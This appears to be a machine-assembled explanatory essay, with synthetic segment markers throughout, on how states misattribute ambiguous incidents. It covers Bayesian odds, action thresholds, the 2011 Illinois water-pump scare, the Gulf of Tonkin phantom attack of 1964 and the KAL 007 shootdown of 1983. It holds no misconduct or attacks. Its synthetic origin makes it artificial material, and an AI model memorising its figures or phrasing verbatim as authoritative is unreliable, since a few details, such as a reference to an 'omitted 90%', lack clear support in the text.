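# Misattributing ambiguous technical incidents to hostile states

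## What misattribution is and how it can arise from sound reasoning

Misattribution means naming the wrong cause, author or intention for an event. Between states, it mostly happens when officials mistake an accident, an error or somebody else's work for a hostile government's deliberate act. In November 2011, for example, a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that hackers using a Russian IP address had broken into a water utility's control system and burned out a pump (The Christian Science Monitor, *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs?*). The Associated Press (2011) reported that the supposed hacker was an American contractor who had logged in while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed.

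That error caused little more than a minor panic. Others have contributed to air strikes, sanctions and war scares. Some resulted from carelessness or bad faith, but a government can also weigh its evidence correctly, choose the option with the lower expected harm, and still accuse or attack the wrong party.

### Four questions and five kinds of cause

Anyone who claims that Russia attacked a pump in Illinois is answering four questions: what happened, who did it, whether they meant it, and whether the state's leaders ordered it. Evidence on one question rarely settles the next. The utility's log showed that somebody had connected from Russia, but it was no evidence that the connection had harmed the pump or that the Russian government wanted it harmed.

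Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes three possible answers to "who did it": the machine, the person pressing the keys and the party ultimately responsible. Xu Manshu writes in a chapter of Levite, Lu and colleagues' *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* that investigators can usually find the machine, although attackers sometimes plant false indicators. Tracing the person or the party takes intelligence that governments usually do not share.

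States also differ in how they are involved with people who attack from their territory. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) describes attacks that governments ignore, encourage, support or conduct. President Biden made this kind of distinction in May 2021, after a ransomware attack led the Colonial Pipeline Company to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. As Levite and colleagues recount, he told the public that there was so far no evidence of Russian involvement, but that there was evidence the attackers were in Russia, and that the Russians had "some responsibility to deal with this".

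Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* that a state is legally responsible for what its officers do in an official capacity, even when they exceed their orders. Their example is a military cyber officer who uses official infrastructure to disable another state's power grid without authorisation. The officer's state is responsible, but a victim who inferred from this correct legal finding that the state's leaders had ordered the act would be mistaken. A public declaration of blame, which they call political attribution, is separate from legal attribution and cannot by itself justify countermeasures in law. They add that automated systems working with little or no human intervention obscure the human agency on which state responsibility has traditionally rested. With such systems, it may be hard to tell whether anyone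 intended the act.

An ambiguous event may have any of five kinds of cause. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, supply real examples of several:

- The victim's own side caused it. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian intrusion.
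- Equipment failed, as the pump in Illinois did.
- A third party did it. American investigators first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks in 1998 that turned out to be the work of three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
- A subordinate of the rival state acted without authority, like the officer in the legal example.
- The rival's leaders ordered it. This does happen, and victims can overlook it: Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage while Stuxnet, a computer worm, was wrecking their centrifuges.

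Baliga and colleagues divide a defender's errors into three types: false alarms, where there was no attack; detection failures, where the defender misses a real attack; and misidentification, where the defender blames the wrong attacker for a real attack. Because they model each attacker as a single decision-maker, they leave out an error that is important between states, where the defender identifies the right country but misjudges its intention. This can happen when one officer's blunder is mistaken for a government decision.

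Misattribution differs from exaggerating a real enemy's strength. A government that thinks its rival has twice as many missiles as it really does is wrong about capability, and it can make that mistake when nothing has happened, whereas misattribution requires an incident. The two mistakes reinforce each other, since officials who overrate a rival's strength and ambitions will suspect it sooner when something breaks. A pretext differs from both because leaders use the incident to justify something they already wanted to do, whatever they believe caused it.

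### What the evidence is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the standard account of how far a piece of evidence should move a suspicion. Of the several forms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), the one that uses odds is the easiest to work with. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Let H be the hypothesis that a hostile state did this on purpose, and E the evidence. Then

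odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The odds before E express the prior, the probability the observer gave to hostile action before looking at the evidence of this incident. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the event was hostile than if it was not.

Two governments can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about whether an attack was likely, because they started with different beliefs about the rival. Suppose the evidence is three times as likely if there was an attack as if there was not. A government that initially put the probability of an attack at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which the evidence raises to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A government that started at 50% goes from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. More argument about the evidence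 will not bring them together, because they already agree on how strongly it points to an attack.

| Prior | After one report (ratio 3) | After two independent reports (ratio 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |

The last column is correct only if the two reports are independent. After the Illinois centre circulated its claim about the pump, the intelligence office of the US Department of Homeland Security repeated it to Congress and the intelligence community, according to a Senate subcommittee finding described in Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump*. An official who read both documents had two reports from one source. Counting them as independent raises a prior of 10% to 50%, when the evidence supports only 25%. This error is hard for the official to notice if the second document does not name the first.

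The denominator of the likelihood ratio is more prone to error. To estimate how probable the evidence would be without an attack, an analyst has to think of innocent explanations for it, and a contractor logging in while on holiday is not an obvious one. If the analyst puts the chance of a Russian log-in without an attack at 1% and the true figure is 10%, the ratio will be ten times too large. Psychological biases make innocent explanations harder to think of, but an unbiased analyst can make the same error by not knowing who works for the utility.

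When there are several suspects, their reputations strongly influence which one a defender blames. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a defender receives a signal, which might include the location of a server or the style of some malicious code. The defender then estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty from how well the signal fits that suspect and how often that suspect is likely to attack. Suppose, to simplify their formula, that false alarms cannot occur and that the signal fits two countries equally well. If the defender believes that one of them attacks nine times as often as the other, it should put the probability that the more frequent attacker is guilty at 90%.

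A less suspect country can therefore hide behind a more suspect one, and investigators who reason well will then blame the wrong country. The attacker can make this error more likely with a false flag, an act designed to leave evidence pointing to someone else. Baliga and colleagues write that, according to American authorities, the Russian military agency GRU did this when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already highly suspect after its hack of Sony Pictures.

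### When to act on a suspicion

A probability alone does not tell a government what to do. Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat attribution as a matter of reducing uncertainty, and how much uncertainty is tolerable depends on the political stakes. A simple rule makes this exact. Let p be the probability that the event was an attack, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss, and let correct choices cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper course when

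p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so that F = 1 and M = 9, the threshold for acting is 10%. For the government that started at 10% and moved to 25%, the expected loss is 0.75 from acting and 2.25 from holding back. It therefore acts, although in three out of four such cases there was no attack. Its reasoning is sound, because it accepts false alarms in order to avoid misses and would make the same choice again. Since its prior was already at the threshold, almost any evidence pointing towards an attack would have led it to act.

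Doctors reason in the same way. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic medical threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This is the same formula, with B in place of M and H in place of F. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes that a threshold of 5% implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating unnecessarily. The threshold also varies with the treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

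A state can justify raising its alert level on a fairly low probability, as with the malaria tablets, but a missile strike, like the chemotherapy, requires a much higher one. If a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a missed chance to strike, the threshold for striking is 90%. A belief of 25% is more than enough to justify an alert but far too low for a strike. Baliga and colleagues reach the same rule for retaliation. If the harm of hitting an innocent party is 1 and the benefit of retaliating is y, the defender retaliates only if the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. With a benefit of 0.2, it must be more than 80% sure.

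One argument for a low threshold is that a state that retaliates only when it is certain gives its adversaries a reason to attack in disguise. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models the trade-off between a credible threat and the risk of escalation through false positives for an alliance whose members vote on retaliation. Under majority rule, a four-member alliance retaliates with an average probability of about 0.92, and an adversary attacks only if the benefit is at least about 11.5 times the cost. But that average omits the scenario in which the members' judgements are almost random, which is close to the situation after an ambiguous incident. Nor does deterrence always favour a quick response. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender able to commit itself in advance may do best to retaliate less after attacks whose authorship is particularly unclear.

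The threshold rule also depends on accurate inputs. If the other side would answer a mistaken strike with a real one, F includes the war that follows, and a government that counted only the cost of its own missiles has set its threshold far too low. The rule also applies only when no further diagnostic information is available, a condition Djulbegovic and colleagues state for the medical case. The crew of a warship with an unidentified aircraft closing on it may have no other test to run. The investigators in Illinois could have phoned the contractor, who told the Associated Press he wondered why none of them had.

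### Which incidents enter the record

The incidents in the following sections run from 1898 to 2026. In each, the cause of an event was unclear, someone able to act on it or spread the accusation attributed it to a hostile state, and enough documents have come out to compare what people knew with what they claimed. A few are included for contrast, because a state did stage the event or because experts still dispute the cause.

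A collection of this kind cannot show how often misreadings escalate, because the incidents that escalate are better documented. An incident that ends in deaths or sanctions leads to inquiries, hearings and, decades later, declassified files, while one that a duty officer correctly dismisses leaves only a log entry. The public record of cyber incidents has a similar gap. Kuehn (2023), in a paper for the think tank ORF America, observes that malicious cyber incidents are ubiquitous but public attributions are rare. States often keep their conclusions private because disclosure is a strategic choice.

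The distortion can be large. Suppose five out of a thousand ambiguous incidents escalate. If historians learn of all five but only ten of the quiet ones, a third of the incidents they know about escalated, although the true rate is half a percent.

The record also omits successful deceptions, because an attack that its victim still mistakes for a mechanical fault, such as a worn bearing, is not recorded as an attack. The record therefore provides no sound estimate of the share of ambiguous incidents that are hostile, which a government needs for its prior. Officials who estimate that share from the incidents they remember are relying on the same skewed sample.

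## The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, the Maddox and the Turner Joy, reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them, but there were no boats. Within hours, President Lyndon Johnson ordered the first American air strikes on North Vietnam. On 7 August, Congress passed the resolution that he later cited as his authority to escalate the war.

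Historians can now trace this mistake almost message by message. In December 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications and electronic emissions), declassified more than 140 documents about it. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) gives most of the credit for the declassification to Matthew Aid, who had requested the key study and alerted The New York Times when he learned that senior NSA officials were trying to block its release. That study, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* by NSA historian Robert Hanyok, drew on 122 intelligence reports, while the agency's official version had used fifteen.

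### The real attack of 2 August

Two American operations overlapped off the North Vietnamese coast that summer. Under a covert programme called OPLAN 34A, South Vietnamese crews trained and supplied by the United States raided coastal installations from fast boats. The destroyer Maddox was on a separate patrol, intercepting North Vietnamese communications from a van lashed to its deck. According to Hanyok, the only coordination between the two programmes was a warning to the destroyers to stay clear of the raids. The North Vietnamese did not know that coordination was so limited. On the night of 30 July raiders shelled the island of Hon Me, and on 2 August, with the Maddox back in the area, three torpedo boats moved to attack it.

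American listening stations had intercepted the preparations for the attack, so the crew was ready. The Maddox fired first, with three warning rounds, but the Johnson administration never admitted this. Gunfire from the Maddox and aircraft from the carrier Ticonderoga damaged all three boats, while a single bullet hit the destroyer.

The intercepts also showed disarray in the North Vietnamese chain of command. Naval headquarters in Haiphong had ordered the boats not to fight by day, but the order reached them at about the same time as targeting information from another base. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought the attack might have been a miscalculation or "an impulsive act of a local commander", and Johnson sent a protest note instead of ordering bombing. So two days before the phantom attack, both men were willing to distinguish the actions of a few boats from the intentions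 of the government in Hanoi.

The raids continued, and on the night of 3 August commandos shelled a radar station at Vinh Son. Hanoi mistakenly accused the two destroyers of taking part, although its forces had lost track of them hours earlier. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the American patrol from the Maddox, had warned that North Vietnam now considered itself at war with the United States. Analysts at Phu Bai, a listening station in South Vietnam, had already misread a search for the damaged torpedo boats as a gathering of attackers.

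### The night of 4 August

Times here are local, and Washington was eleven hours behind. At 18:15 marines at Phu Bai sent the Maddox an urgent warning of a possible North Vietnamese operation against the patrol that night. A second message, 25 minutes later, called the action imminent and named three boats. Herrick told his superiors that he expected an attack and headed southeast, away from the coast. The night was exceptionally dark, with rain squalls and waves of up to six feet.

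Shortly after 20:00 the Maddox's radar showed ships more than forty miles away and aircraft that probably did not exist. None of those ships came within 27 miles. Another contact, fifteen miles away and approaching at thirty knots, disappeared at 21:31, after pilots had flown to the spot and found no vessel there. At 21:34 a new contact appeared 9,800 yards to the east, closing at nearly forty knots. Three minutes later it seemed to turn sharply away, and officers on the Maddox took this for the turn a boat makes after launching a torpedo. Both destroyers opened fire at about 21:40.

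For two hours the Maddox and the Turner Joy swerved and shot at radar contacts that came from every direction and vanished after a few sweeps. The Turner Joy alone fired more than 300 rounds. The Maddox's sonar operators reported 26 torpedoes. The entire North Vietnamese fleet could have launched only 24, from twelve torpedo boats with two torpedoes each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Encounters in the Tonkin Gulf* (2012). James Stockdale, a navy pilot who searched from low altitude for over ninety minutes, saw "nothing but black sea and American firepower". Some sailors, however, were sure they had seen torpedo wakes, a searchlight or the outline of a boat. Moïse (2019) writes in *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*, the most detailed reconstruction of the night, that almost everyone on the two ships believed at the time that they were under attack.

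The shooting stopped at about 23:40 local time, and within an hour Herrick had doubts about the attack. In a message that reached Washington at 13:27 on 4 August, he wrote that many of the contacts and torpedoes appeared doubtful and that "freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonarmen may have accounted for many reports." He added that nobody on the Maddox had seen a boat, and he suggested a complete evaluation before any further action.

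### The decision to strike

According to Hanyok's chronology, Johnson approved a retaliatory strike early that afternoon, but McNamara still wanted confirmation that an attack had occurred. Several headquarters were pressing Herrick for answers, and at 14:48 Washington time he replied that the original ambush was genuine and that what followed was confusing. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, just after 16:00 McNamara asked Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, whether there might have been no attack at all. Sharp conceded that there was a "slight possibility". They agreed to leave the strike order in force but wait for a definite report, which Sharp expected by 18:00.

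In mid-afternoon, the NSA issued a translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese account of the battle. It reported two American planes shot down and included the words "we sacrificed two ships". Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, quotes Sharp telling a general at the Pentagon that the translation "pins it down better than anything so far". McNamara was also satisfied and released the strikes.

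When McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reviewed the case late that afternoon, they relied on five points:

- A searchlight had lit up the Turner Joy as automatic weapons fired on it.
- Men on one of the destroyers had seen the lights of a boat's bridge.
- A North Vietnamese patrol boat had shot at two American aircraft.
- The North Vietnamese had announced the sacrifice of two boats.
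- Admiral Sharp had determined that there was an attack.

The third and fourth reasons came from the same translation, and Sharp had just said how much weight he put on it. Three of the five reasons therefore depended on one document. This is the same double counting that turned one report about the Illinois pump into two.

Johnson announced the strikes on television shortly before midnight. Carrier aircraft flew 64 sorties against naval bases and supporting facilities. The United States lost two planes; one pilot was killed and the other captured. On 7 August Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, with only two dissenting votes in the Senate. The resolution authorised the president to "take all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression. Congress never gave any other authority for committing forces to Vietnam. Officials had drafted a similar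 resolution in June, but Johnson had shelved it because he feared looking immoderate before the November election.

### Where the errors came from

The Phu Bai warning was an interpretation of part of a message. Hanyok found that the intercepted text was an instruction for some boats to prepare for military operations that night, and that it did not mention an enemy, a target or the American ships. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a march or movement, which for a boat could be a voyage. Navy analysts at San Miguel in the Philippines, who had the same intercept, read it as an arrangement for refuelling. They gave their version a lower priority, so it came out two hours after the destroyers had ceased fire. At almost the moment the shooting began, Phu Bai itself reported that one of the supposed attackers, a torpedo boat damaged on 2 August, was under tow. Herrick could not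 know any of this and thought the warning described an intercepted plan.

The ships' sensors were in poor condition and the weather was bad. The Maddox's long-range air-search radar and the Turner Joy's fire-control radar had both been out of order on 2 August. The man directing the Maddox's main guns could never hold a target and concluded that he was aiming at storm swells. When a destroyer turned hard, its rudders reflected the noise of its own propellers into the sonar, and inexperienced operators mistook this for a torpedo. The officers then ordered another turn to avoid it, which caused another false detection. The Turner Joy's sonar never detected a torpedo all night.

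The first reported torpedo was a spike of noise that a sonar operator on the Maddox heard but did not call a torpedo. Officers elsewhere in the ship decided it was one because they had just watched the radar contact turn away. The contact was then 6,200 yards off, while North Vietnamese boats were supposed to launch at under 1,000.

The NSA's translation contained several errors. San Miguel's analysts had reported the sacrifice of "two comrades", but someone at the NSA changed "comrades" to "ships". The Vietnamese words, *dong chi* and *tau*, are not easy to confuse. Nobody has explained the change, and the original Vietnamese text is missing from the agency's archive. Hanyok notes in his 2006 article that the "comrades" version contributed to officials' doubts that afternoon, until the "ships" version arrived.

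The translation also joined two messages into one. The first, about shooting at planes and losing two comrades, almost certainly described the fight of 2 August. The second had its own serial number and was about the evening of 4 August, but it reported only that aircraft appeared to be falling into the sea and that an enemy ship might be damaged. Its sender did not claim to have fired at anything. Hanyok thinks observers on or near the coast had seen American flares, star shells and gun flashes.

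The timing of the first message should have ruled it out in any case. A North Vietnamese operator logged it for transmission at 22:42, about an hour after the destroyers opened fire and an hour before they stopped. Somebody had to draft and encrypt it first, and the information had probably already passed through another station. Hanyok concludes that the original report was written at or before the first American shot. The NSA's analysts did not draw attention to these times, and readers in Washington saw a document issued about three hours after the battle ended.

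One of the agency's linguists later recalled the decision to connect the message with that night as a mental "coin toss". The deciding factor was that the interception coincided with the destroyers' reports of an attack. The agency had therefore used those reports to date the translation that seemed to confirm them. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the translation was very weak evidence of an attack, because a message about 2 August was likely to turn up on 4 August whether or not anyone was attacking.

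The absence of North Vietnamese signals on 4 August was better evidence. On 2 August American listeners had heard shore commands, tracking reports and relays between boats. On 4 August they heard none of these, and the last accurate position the North Vietnamese are known to have passed on was more than five hours old when the shooting began. Boats from the nearest suggested base would have had to travel at nearly seventy miles an hour to reach the spot where the Maddox first detected them.

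### Hanyok's charge and the NSA's rebuttal

Few people now argue that the crews lied. According to the New York Public Library's description of the first edition of his book, Moïse considered the original report "a genuine mistake" rather than an excuse invented for escalation. Witnesses later disagreed about whether there had been an attack. Moïse concluded that there had not, based on the intercepts, the destroyers' radar records and the interrogation of North Vietnamese torpedo-boat personnel captured later in the war.

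Hanyok accepts that the first errors were honest but criticizes what NSA staff did next. He counted 59 intelligence reports bearing on the supposed attack. The agency's October 1964 chronology included only six, all suggesting North Vietnamese aggression. The other 53 included reports of boats under tow, outdated positions for the destroyers and orders to keep away from them. The agency also did not use a North Vietnamese summary intercepted on 6 August, which covered the fighting on 2 and 5 August but did not mention the 4th.

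Hanyok writes that in the days after the strikes, analysts took fragments out of context. One NSA summary cited the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy" as confirmation of the battle. The original intercept, sent hours after the shooting, gave instructions for what a torpedo boat must do when it met the enemy. Another summary described two single-propeller aircraft, probably American, as North Vietnamese bombers shadowing the destroyers. Hanyok writes that the evidence was not manufactured, so the U.S. Naval Institute's account overstates his case when it says he found some intercepts "falsified". He also rejects the idea that the White House pressed analysts for a particular answer. He thinks the analysts believed in the attack and explained away whatever did not fit it.

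Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy and records, replied in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He agreed that there had been no attack, but denied that the agency had withheld or skewed anything. He said its reports had gone to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that even the doubt over "comrades" and "boats" had reached Johnson. He described the October chronology as an internal history. He also argued that the marines at Phu Bai had made "a prudent assumption", since most commanders would rather have a false warning than none.

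Hanyok answered that the chronology came out of a joint review proposed to the heads of both the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. He also corrected Giles, who had quoted McNamara as telling the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor" in the strikes. The transcript shows that Senator Stuart Symington said those words and McNamara agreed, but McNamara had just said that he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts. The telephone records of 4 August are better evidence than McNamara's answer, which he gave four years later under hostile questioning. They show that he and Sharp waited until they were satisfied with the translation.

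Giles's argument about the omitted 90% is stronger. The chronology appeared ten weeks after the strikes and went to ten recipients, so its omissions do not show what Johnson could see on 4 August. Many field translations did not exist that day, because the NSA did not ask its stations for all their intercepts until 7 August. The omissions did their damage later, when the agency used the chronology to answer Congress in 1968 and 1975.

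His defence of Phu Bai is also sound, within limits. Putting two destroyers on alert takes little effort, so a modest suspicion justifies it. But the station's own later report undercut the warning before Johnson approved the strikes, and nobody at the NSA told the warning's recipients that it no longer held. Instead the agency suggested, with no intercept to support it, that other boats from a base further south must have been responsible.

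### What Johnson and McNamara knew

Before the bombing began, McNamara knew that the commander on the scene had questioned most of the reported action and that Sharp could not rule out a complete mistake. Johnson recalled in his memoirs that experts had told him the "two comrades" might be either two boats or two men. Neither McNamara nor Johnson knew that the NSA had merged two messages, or that the first was about an earlier fight.

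Johnson and McNamara knew about the covert raids. In a recorded call on the morning after the first attack, McNamara told Johnson there was "no question" that the raids had a bearing on it. At a National Security Council meeting on 4 August, Johnson asked whether the North Vietnamese wanted a war. John McCone, the director of the CIA, who like everyone else there wrongly believed that a second attack had happened, said no, they were reacting defensively to attacks on their islands. On 6 August McNamara assured senators that the Navy "was not aware of" any South Vietnamese actions, "if there were any". The evidence that he misled Congress about the raids is much stronger than any evidence that he knew the second attack had not happened.

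Waiting for daylight would have done little harm. Nobody on the destroyers was hurt, and Herrick had proposed an air search for wreckage in the morning. But Johnson wanted to announce the reprisal on television that evening. He was running against Barry Goldwater, who accused him of weakness. The election and a draft resolution made the incident useful to Johnson, which raises the suspicion that it was a pretext, but he could have exploited the attack while sincerely believing it had happened.

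Six weeks later, on 18 September, two other destroyers, the Morton and the Richard S. Edwards, also fired at radar contacts. Their crews fired almost 300 rounds and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs prepared another strike, but this time they ordered a search for debris first. Searchers found no wreckage or oil slick, and Johnson ordered no retaliation.

A few days after the supposed second attack, Johnson remarked that the "stupid sailors were just shooting at flying fish". McNamara took far longer to doubt it. In 1968 he was still telling the Senate that "unimpeachable" intelligence established the attack. In 1972 the NSA's deputy director, Louis Tordella, conceded to a Senate staff member that the crucial intercept could refer to the events of 2 August, but McNamara's 1995 memoirs still called the second attack "probable but not certain". Air & Space Forces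 Magazine recounts that he later recanted, and in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War* he said that the attack didn't happen.

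## Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and the war scare of 1983

Early on 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 near Sakhalin, an island north of Japan, killing all 269 people on board. The Boeing 747 was flying from New York to Seoul and had strayed hundreds of miles off course. Soviet commanders thought it was an American spy plane. American leaders then accused the Soviet Union of knowingly killing airline passengers, although their own intelligence analysts were already finding that the Soviets had made a mistake. Unlike the reported second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, this attack did happen, but each government misjudged the other's intentions.

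### How the airliner left its route

Shortly after the plane took off from a refuelling stop in Anchorage, the crew set the autopilot to hold a heading of 245 degrees, to comply with an air traffic control clearance. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (2013), they should then have switched to inertial navigation, which would have steered the plane through ten waypoints just outside Soviet territory. The autopilot could make that change only within 7.5 miles of the planned route. Further away, it kept to the old heading even if a pilot had turned the switch. The plane held the same heading for about five hours. It was already 12 miles too far north when it reached Bethel in western Alaska, and 100 miles off course when it neared a waypoint about 200 miles out to sea.

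In 1993 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or selected inertial navigation too far from the route, and had not noticed. Asaf Degani, a NASA scientist, found more than a dozen reports of crews making this kind of mistake with the same autopilot. They had selected inertial navigation without realising that inertial navigation was not steering the plane.

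Western investigators could not establish any of this in 1983, because the Soviet government recovered the flight recorders and kept them secret. Russia released them only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Paul Cleveland, then deputy head of the American embassy in Seoul, recalled in an interview published by ADST, an oral history project for diplomats, that American investigators suspected a wrong entry in the navigation computers. *U.S. Data Said to Conclude Soviet Mistook Korean Plane* (Engelberg, 1986) reports a similar theory from an airline pilot, who thought a single miscoded digit could have started the error. The ICAO settled on a different mechanism, but both theories were right that the crew had made a mistake.

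### The order to fire

An American RC-135, a reconnaissance plane derived from the Boeing 707, was circling off the Kamchatka peninsula that night to collect data on an expected Soviet missile test. American officials insisted that it never came within 75 nautical miles of the airliner. Engelberg's article, which summarises an investigation by the journalist Seymour Hersh, gives two American explanations of the mix-up. The Air Force's electronic intelligence command thought that Soviet radar operators had mistaken the airliner entering Soviet airspace for the RC-135. The NSA told Congress that the Soviets had tracked the RC-135 back towards its base and assumed that the airliner belonged to another American intelligence programme. The ICAO's later finding is closer to the Air Force's view.

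Soviet air defence forces were already tense. The US Navy had just finished a large exercise in the north Pacific, American reconnaissance flights were frequent, and the missile test was due that day. The intruder then crossed Kamchatka and got away. The local commander had expected a reconnaissance plane to stay outside Soviet airspace, so he waited several minutes before launching interceptors, and four MiG-23s ran low on fuel before they could catch up. As the plane approached Sakhalin, it was about to escape a second time.

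Most of what the Soviets then learned was about equally likely whether the target was a spy plane or an airliner (a likelihood ratio close to one), so it should hardly have changed the commanders' suspicion. One commander said that four contrails would mean an RC-135, but a 747 also has four engines. Controllers asked a pilot to switch on a system that would show whether the target was Soviet, but not whether it was American or Korean. Soviet stations called on an emergency frequency and got no answer. A spy plane's crew would probably have ignored the call, but an airliner crew who thought they were on course had no reason to be listening.

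Major Gennadiy Osipovich, flying an Su-15, could see the target's blinking light. He fired his cannon to alert its crew, but his shells were armour-piercing rather than incendiary, so they were hard to see in the dark. Air traffic controllers in Tokyo then told the airliner to climb to 35,000 feet. It slowed as it climbed, and the Soviets took this for an evasive manoeuvre. When the order to fire came, Osipovich complained that it should have come earlier, because he was already level with the target. He dropped below it, pulled up and fired two missiles at 3:26 a.m. Tokyo time. The airliner stayed in the air for at least 12 more minutes.

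Soviet rules required a pilot to identify an intruder by sight before attacking. According to Engelberg, a deputy air defence commander in Khabarovsk reminded the Sakhalin base of this rule. He had been trying to reach the head of the Air Defence Forces in Moscow about shooting down an American military intruder. After three failed attempts to use a scrambler, he spoke on an open line, and the NSA recorded part of the call. The base told the pilot to signal with cannon fire and to attack if that did not work, but nobody asked him to describe the plane.

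One commander said that their orders were to shoot down the target even over neutral territory. If so, the usual excuse for such haste, that the target was about to leave Soviet airspace, does not hold, and Osipovich could have spent another minute looking at it.

### The charge of deliberate murder

American and Japanese listening posts had recorded the fighters' radio traffic. In an urgent telegram, the National Security Agency (1983) reported that at least one fighter based on Sakhalin had fired missiles, possibly in "hostile action" against the missing airliner. Secretary of State George Shultz announced the attack at 10:45 a.m. Washington time on 1 September and accused the pilot of knowingly firing at a civilian plane.

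Intelligence officials did not go that far in their first assessment, made the same day. They noted that the Soviets had never referred to the target as an airliner, but thought the pilot should have been able to identify it. By that afternoon, according to the historian Matthew Aid, fuller NSA translations showed that the Soviets might have believed they were tracking an RC-135. By 2 September officials had concluded that the Soviets thought they were pursuing a reconnaissance plane for most or all of the overflight. J. Edward Fox, an assistant secretary of state, disclosed the assessments of 1 and 2 September in letters to Congressman Lee Hamilton, who released the letters after Hersh raised the issue in a 1986 book. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet* presents the assessments alongside President Ronald Reagan's statements.

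On 4 September Reagan told congressional leaders that there was "definite proof that they intentionally shot down that unarmed civilian airplane." According to a State Department *Editorial Note* on the crisis, he disliked both of his staff's drafts of the next day's speech and rewrote it himself. On the evening of 5 September he told the country that there was "no way a pilot could mistake this for anything other than a civilian airliner." The next day his ambassador to the United Nations, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the Security Council that it was a "calculated attack" and played the intercepted recordings. She used the Japanese tape because it was clearer than the American one. According to an in-house NSA article published in The Intercept's *The KAL 007 Shootdown* (2017), playing it exposed a secret partnership and damaged the NSA's relations with its Japanese counterpart for years.

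It is not known whether Reagan had read the assessments of 1 and 2 September, but others in the government held the view he rejected. Air Force intelligence dissented at the time, and Cleveland recalled that the embassy in Seoul already understood the Soviet error when Reagan spoke. The head of intelligence at the American military command there agreed with Cleveland. Cleveland was speaking more than a decade later, but Fox's letters support his account.

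Fox defended Reagan by arguing that the Soviets had an obligation to identify the plane before they shot it down. They did have that obligation, and they also broke their own rule. Reagan also had good reason to distrust Moscow. A Soviet diplomat told Shultz that Soviet forces had warned the plane off and that it must have crashed afterwards. On 2 September, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Korean Plane Downed*, the Soviet news agency TASS mentioned warning shots and a spy mission but not the shootdown. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, admitted the shootdown only on 9 September. Soviet officials also claimed that the airliner had flown without lights, although their own pilot had reported a blinking light.

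This is a good case for recklessness and concealment, but Reagan had accused the Soviets of knowing they were shooting at an airliner. A government that had killed 269 people by mistake would also have plenty of reason to lie about it, so the lies were weak evidence that the killing was deliberate. Analysts had written that the Soviet pilot should have recognised that the plane was an airliner, but Reagan claimed that the pilot had recognised it. Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, thought the proper charge was something like criminally negligent manslaughter. He added that the official American position never changed.

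The shootdown was politically useful to Reagan, who cited it in support of higher military spending. A month later, Shultz, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, described one lesson of the shootdown as "that the Soviets were acting like Soviets". But Reagan rejected Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's call for Shultz to cancel his meeting with the Soviet foreign minister. He also kept the arms control talks going and confined direct sanctions largely to aviation. Thomas Simons, who ran the State Department's Soviet office, recalled that the affair nevertheless froze relations, which had just begun to improve, into the election year of 1984.

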